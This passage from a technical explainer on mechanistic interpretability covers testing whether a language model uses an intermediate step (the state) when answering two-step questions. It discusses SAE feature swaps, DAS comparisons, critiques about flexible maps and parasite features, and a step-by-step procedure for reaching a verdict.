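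| Features swapped | Base: capital of the state containing Dallas | Base: flower of the state containing Dallas | Base: telephone area code of Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | bluebonnet | 214 |
| City (input) | Sacramento | poppy | 510 |
| State (intermediate) | Sacramento | poppy | 214 |
| Answer (output) | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |

The flower question identifies output features, because a "say Sacramento" feature promotes the same word whatever the question is. The area code question identifies input features, because its answer depends on the city and should stay the same when only the state is swapped. These are the expected answers for clean swaps, but a swap may raise the logit of the expected answer without changing the model's answer, so recording logits is also useful.

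Anthropic's "biggest rival" control for the Kobe Bryant prompt also changed the question, but it compared the effects of ablating features and didn't swap them.

Another control is to run the model on the Oakland prompt while holding the Texas and California features at their values from the Dallas prompt. If the city affects the answer only through these features, the model should still answer "Austin".

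This can also give a rough estimate of how much the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento" is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt, a change of 8. If changing Dallas to Oakland while holding the state features fixed only lowers the difference from 4 to 2, about a quarter of the city's effect bypasses these features. The figure is approximate because some of that quarter could pass through state features missing from the group, and because the later layers aren't linear.

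### How well SAE features match known variables

A swap can also fail because the dictionary divides the activations badly. Mueller and colleagues tested this with tasks for which they could write down a plausible algorithm. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the model might find the position of the correct option and then retrieve its letter. If the source's correct option is second, the swap should make the model answer the base question with the letter of the second option. The position is an intermediate result because it differs from both the question's words and the answer.

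They compared five ways to choose what to swap in the residual stream. One selected from the vector's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The other four were:

- the whole vector
- a selection of the vector's individual coordinates
- a selection of features from public SAEs
- directions learned by *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts them until as many swaps as possible succeed on training examples

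For the coordinates and SAE features, a separate training step chose which ones to swap. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | Whole vector | Coordinates | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, simple questions about colours | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Position of the correct option, school science questions | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
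| A city's continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| A city's country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Whether to carry a one | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

The SAE features did worse than the raw coordinates in every row. In Gemma 2 2B, they were ahead by one point at the best layer for three variables, but Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features generally aren't better than coordinates. DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because its training optimizes the directions for this test.

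For the two position variables, swapping the whole vector at the best layer worked better than swapping the selected SAE features, so the vector contained information that those features did not fully transfer. The colour task had only about 100 training examples, which may have been too few to select features well from a large dictionary, but the gap also appeared in the science task, which had over 2,000.

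At the best layer, SAE features scored only 57% on the country tests, where a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. This is because half of the tests ask about the swapped attribute, so the answer should change, and the other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. The country test also lacks an unstated intermediate result, since the country is itself the answer whenever the question asks for it.

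Given these results, a failed SAE swap is weak evidence that the model skips a step. Trying DAS on the same prompts is a sensible next check. The results are less informative about a successful swap, and the benchmark doesn't include a question like the Dallas one.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team extended DAS in two ways. Both extensions combine directions through a non-linear function, and the more flexible one adds a small neural network during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version raised the average score for continents from 75% to 84% and for countries from 58% to 70%, but it didn't improve the score for carrying a one (53%, compared with 54% for DAS). The competition had no new results for SAE features. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues also warn that a flexible method might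 learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

### The objection from flexible mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem has no limit if researchers allow any method of translating activations into variables. An *alignment map* $\phi$ translates an activation vector $h$ into new coordinates. The researcher replaces the first $k$ coordinates with those from the source and translates the result back:

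$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\left(\phi(h_c)_{1 \ldots k},\; \phi(h_b)_{k+1 \ldots d}\right)$$

The map $\phi$ has to be reversible. DAS uses a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in the original space. But if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task passes the test for every algorithm that solves that task.

This follows from two of the assumptions: each input has its own distinct activation vector, and for every possible output, some vector makes the later layers produce it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work like a lookup table, supplying for each mixture of coordinates a vector that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a map could make a "Texas" swap succeed even in a model that goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

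To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues used the task of naming the recipient of a gift, which was also used to test RelP. The variable they looked for was the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger models learn the task. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, even before the model began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

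Rotations gave more sensible results, with accuracy that rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

One reply is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy on the test names was low. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside the training set.

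*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm, but argues that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a model decides whether a price lies between two others by comparing numbers, that explanation should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

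A second reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but they know of no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one.

The objection is weaker against Anthropic's swap than against DAS. Anthropic trained its dictionary to reproduce the model's activations, not to make particular swaps succeed, so training could not have fitted the California features to the expected capitals. The researchers chose which features to group and how strongly to activate them, but those choices allow far less freedom than training a map with many layers.

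### Parasite features

Even a linear map can produce a variable that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can do this by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the prompts and one that controls the output.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is above 0 and singular otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so their vectors are $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. Now swap the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, taking its value from "the woman":

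$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)$$

The second coordinate is now positive, so the model produces a plural verb. This result wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". If we instead replace the entire vector with the one for "the woman", the second coordinate is still −0.5 and the verb stays singular.

Sutter and colleagues found this kind of false variable for gender and verb number in Pythia 1B. They found another for carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B, where DAS had done poorly. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. The swaps worked well, but removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the two coordinates, but not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for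 an ablation.

They also moved activations to many points in this two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each one. For a genuine feature, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false carry variable, sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change, so moving an activation from one group towards the other had no effect. Moving it at right angles to that direction changed the answer by 10.

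Another control is to look for a variable that shouldn't exist. The same signal for carrying a one could also be made to change sums by amounts other than 10, which no carrying rule would do. If a method finds a nonsensical variable as easily as the proposed one, its success is weak evidence that the model uses the proposed one.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to take this criticism. Makelov and colleagues had earlier called a similar effect an illusion because it used directions that the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues base their case on the two directions being causally unrelated, which is hard to define precisely in a network. They suspect that an SAE could merge two such directions into one feature, but they haven't tested this.

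### The procedure from ranking to verdict

1. Write down the expected step, and check that the model answers the full question and each part correctly. If it doesn't, choose another question.
2. Rank the features by attribution at one layer, using several baseline tokens and every position, and ablate the highest-ranked ones. If a plausible bridge feature appears, go to step 4.
3. If none appears, look up the bridge feature's activation, then repeat the ranking at other layers. Run the same search on a prompt with a known bridge. If the known bridge is missing too, change the dictionary or the method and return to step 2. If only the new bridge is missing, use the diagnostic table in the previous section to choose the next test.
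4. Test each candidate on new prompts that change the city, the question and the state separately. If it follows the city or the answer instead of the state, return to step 2 and look for another candidate.
5. Ablate the candidates one at a time and as a group. If the answer's logit hardly changes, they may be by-products or the group may be incomplete. Return to step 3 and look for related features at other layers and positions.
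6. Swap the candidates for those of another state, at the strengths they have on that state's prompt, and ask about the capital, the flower and the area code. If the area code changes, the group contains input features. If the model answers "Sacramento" to every question, it contains output features. In either case, remove them and repeat from step 4. If the swap has no effect, try directions learned with DAS before concluding that the model doesn't use the state.
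7. Change the city while holding the state features fixed. If the answer follows the new city, return to step 5 to look for missing state features. If there are none, the model probably relies mainly on a shortcut.
8. Repeat the swaps with cities, states and wordings that played no part in choosing or training anything. For learned directions, also try to fit a nonsensical variable and run the method on a model with random weights. If the success rate collapses on new material, or the controls do equally well, return to step 6 with a simpler map.
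9. If the candidates pass, conclude that they carry the state on this kind of question in this model, and report the swap's success rate and the estimated share of the effect that bypasses them. If they affect the answer but much of the city's influence takes another route, the verdict is that the model uses both the intermediate step and a shortcut. If they fail, the verdict applies to these candidates, and the model may still carry the state in a form that the dictionary doesn't capture.
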